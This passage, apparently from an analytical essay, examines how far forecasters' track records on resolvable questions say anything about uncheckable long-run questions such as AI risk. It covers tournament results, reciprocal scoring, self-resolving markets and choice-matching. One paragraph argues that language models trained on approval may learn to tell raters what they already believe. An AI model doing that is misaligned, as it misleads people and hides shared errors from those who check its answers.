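| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

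On the Olympiad question, both groups were confident and wrong. Their Brier scores were about 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One such miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% probability should happen about one time in 43. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they count for less than four independent errors would, because they probably share a cause. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all four.

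The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Whom to trust therefore depends partly on which questions are counted. The groups tied across all 38 questions, but the experts did better on the four about AI, and they were also more worried about AI. Those four questions are more relevant to whether to share that worry, but they all concern a single trend.

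### What a correlation near zero can show

The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Even with all 169 participants, chance could easily move a correlation by 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in these scores reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

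The correlation also doesn't show whether near-term skill carries over to long-run questions. If skill does carry over, the best forecasters' estimates for 2100 should be closer to the truth, and therefore to one another, than the worst forecasters' estimates. The best forecasters' average could still match everyone else's, which would give a correlation of zero. Comparing the spread of estimates among the most and least accurate participants would be more informative, although the best forecasters might also agree because they share a mistake.

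Experts and superforecasters scored about equally on the near-term questions, so a user can't rely on this record to decide which group to believe about long-run risk. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters.

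### Accuracy at longer horizons

Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, had earlier found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Superforecasters can see further ahead than most people, but only by about 240 days, according to the figures given earlier. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for better forecasting methods but allow that these may help only over the next one to five years. The tournament's resolved questions had horizons of at most about three years, while its questions about 2100 had a horizon of 78 years.

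A forecaster who knows less about 2100 than about 2025 will be less accurate about it, but can stay calibrated by giving less extreme probabilities. Their record on near-term questions is misleading if their confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy, as often happens when language models move from easy questions to hard ones.

Small shared mistakes can also grow with time. Suppose every member of a panel expects some quantity to grow by 20% a year, but it grows by 30%. After one year, the actual value is only 8% above their forecast, a gap that noise in the data could easily hide. After ten years it is more than twice their forecast, and after 75 years about 400 times, though the panel would agree just as closely at every horizon.

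### Not yet resolved, too costly to resolve, or never resolvable

The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming Bostrom as the judge gives a vague question a clear answer, but that answer records his opinion, which could be wrong.

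Other questions would cost too much to resolve, such as whether each of a thousand published experiments would replicate. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. Lehmann points out that ordinary scoring still makes honesty the best strategy if there is any chance that someone will check and score the answer. Replicating a random sample of the experiments would therefore give people a reason to answer honestly and measure a panel's reliability on the full thousand.

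Some questions can never be resolved. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government rejected, even if we assume there is a correct answer. People may not even agree that questions about machine consciousness, or about which of two outcomes is morally worse, have correct answers.

Extinction is a special case because people can score forecasts about it only if it hasn't happened. Forecasters who always dismiss the risk will therefore look perfect on those questions, whether or not they are right to dismiss it. Lehmann describes a similar problem with bankruptcy. An employee who will be paid only if the firm survives has a strong incentive to say it has no chance of failing.

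### Which way the differences bias a record

People choose questions for a calibration set partly because they know how to settle them. The UQ project, for example, filtered out unclear questions. Such filtering probably makes a panel look more reliable than it is, because a question without clear criteria may also lack clear evidence, though this is a plausible guess rather than a measured effect.

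The short horizon also usually makes prediction easier, and Tetlock's results and the success of the no-change rule support this. But there are exceptions, and it is easier, for example, to predict whether share prices will be higher in thirty years than whether they will be higher tomorrow.

Forecasters who see their scores can correct their mistakes on questions that resolve. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe existential risk as a field where such feedback is slow, so forecasters' record on questions with feedback will tend to overstate their skill on the rest. Feedback on agreement alone can make answers worse. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, people repeatedly played a game that paid them based on how their reports compared with other players' reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and were less truthful than people who received a fixed payment.

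Developers can train language models against the outcomes of questions that resolve. When nobody can check an answer, they have to rely on the approval of people or other models. In one of Lehmann's examples, two players earn a reward when they give the same label to a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. Similarly, a model that learns from approval may learn to give the answer its raters already believe. If several companies' raters share a misconception, their models could agree on it while having excellent records on forecasts. Those records would then overstate how reliable the models' agreement is on questions that can't be checked, and nobody can measure by how much without knowing the true answers.

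If a question has no factual answer, a panel's track record can neither overstate nor understate the chance that the panel is correct. When a panel agrees on a moral question, we may learn a lot about what its members would say, but the chance that they are correct has no accepted meaning.

### Reciprocal scoring

Several researchers have tried to reward good forecasts without waiting for the question to resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to research the question carefully too.

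Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

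Their more general model assumes that each forecaster's evidence is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. A shared misconception breaks this assumption. Suppose the true number of deaths is 500 million, but everyone's evidence centres on 300 million, with a standard deviation of 100 million. With 25 people on each team, the two medians will typically differ by about 35 million or less, and both will be about 200 million too low. More research would shrink the gap between the medians but not this error.

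Someone who discovers the mistake would lose money by reporting it. Karger and colleagues give each forecaster a penalty of α times the squared distance from the truth, because people care about being right, and π times the squared distance from the others' average. A forecaster who knows that the truth is 500 million but expects the others to average 300 million does best with

forecast = (α × 500 + π × 300) / (α + π) million.

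If this person cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best forecast is 350 million. A larger prize moves that forecast even closer to the shared error.

Karger and colleagues address this problem by using large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This approach works for facts that people can look up, but not if everyone reads the same evidence and draws the same wrong conclusion.

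Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised trial with 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One group could win prizes for accuracy, the reciprocal scoring group could win prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that nobody would score their forecasts. Median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. Accuracy prizes did slightly better on a secondary measure that used the full range of each forecast (−0.61 against −0.51).

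As Lehmann points out, this differs somewhat from the mechanism that Karger and colleagues propose. Instead of predicting another group like themselves, the participants were predicting superforecasters, who had much better records and were competing for accuracy prizes. The truth therefore still influenced the forecasts they were trying to predict, which it can't do on a question that never resolves.

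A second trial, in August 2020, comes closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams never communicated, but their estimates of the lives each policy would save in 2020 had a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year.

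An epidemic larger than expected leaves more deaths to prevent, so the teams' estimates of lives saved were probably too low as well. These errors don't show that the teams ranked the policies wrongly. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the low position of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. They found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy, though Karger and colleagues note that the order in the question was stricter than most real ones.

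Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that language models already predict one another's answers better than they judge what is true, so rewarding them for these predictions could be especially risky.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters take turns instead of working in separate teams. Each one sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some private evidence and gives a new probability. After every forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns money by having moved the market towards its final value. If a forecaster changes the probability of yes from *q* to *p* and the final forecast is *r*, the payment is

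r × ln(p / q) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − p) / (1 − q)].

Someone who moves the market from 50% to 60% earns about 0.10 if it ends at 80% and loses about 0.10 if it ends at 30%. If everyone repeats the existing forecast, nobody earns anything, which discourages lazy agreement.

The idea is that the last forecaster has seen the most evidence, so their forecast can stand in for the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, meaning nobody expects to gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and each bring at least a minimum amount of information. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent once we know the true answer.

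Independence is hard to achieve because it takes many pieces of evidence to outweigh a false report. If each forecaster's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, the bound that Srinivasan and colleagues derive requires 45 later forecasters to guarantee that a forecaster expects the final probability to be within one percentage point of their own honest estimate. Language models may not provide that many independent pieces of evidence, however many take part, since thirty answers to the Fermi questions were worth fewer than two independent ones.

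A shared misconception would do the same damage here as in reciprocal scoring. If everyone has learned the same false claim, the market will end there, and the formula will pay the people who pushed it in that direction. A forecaster who knows better will lose money by moving the market back, unless later forecasters find the correction convincing.

Srinivasan and colleagues offer proofs but did not run a trial, and they call for tests on both resolvable and unresolvable questions. Lehmann describes a real market that ended in a similar way, in which psychologists bet on which published findings would replicate. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the bets at the final prices, and nobody objected. But the traders had expected real results to decide the bets, so their accuracy is not evidence that a market works when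 everyone knows the questions will never be resolved.

### Linking uncheckable questions to checkable ones

Another option is to pair each uncheckable question with one that will resolve. In *choice-matching*, people answer both, and their reward depends partly on how well others who gave the same answer to the uncheckable question did on the checkable one. In Lehmann's example, people forecast the share of the world's energy that will come from fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone in 2030. Someone sceptical about fusion should expect other sceptics to forecast the milestone well, and so has a reason to answer the 2100 question honestly and be grouped with them.

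This depends on people believing the two questions are linked. A study in Warsaw paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their willingness to donate to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two rose together, and 25% thought one fell as the other rose.

In a Forecasting Research Institute project, 22 participants from the two sides worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk from AI. A panel's record on questions like these would be more relevant to long-run risk than its record on oil prices. The value of that record would still depend on whether the participants are right about what the answers imply.
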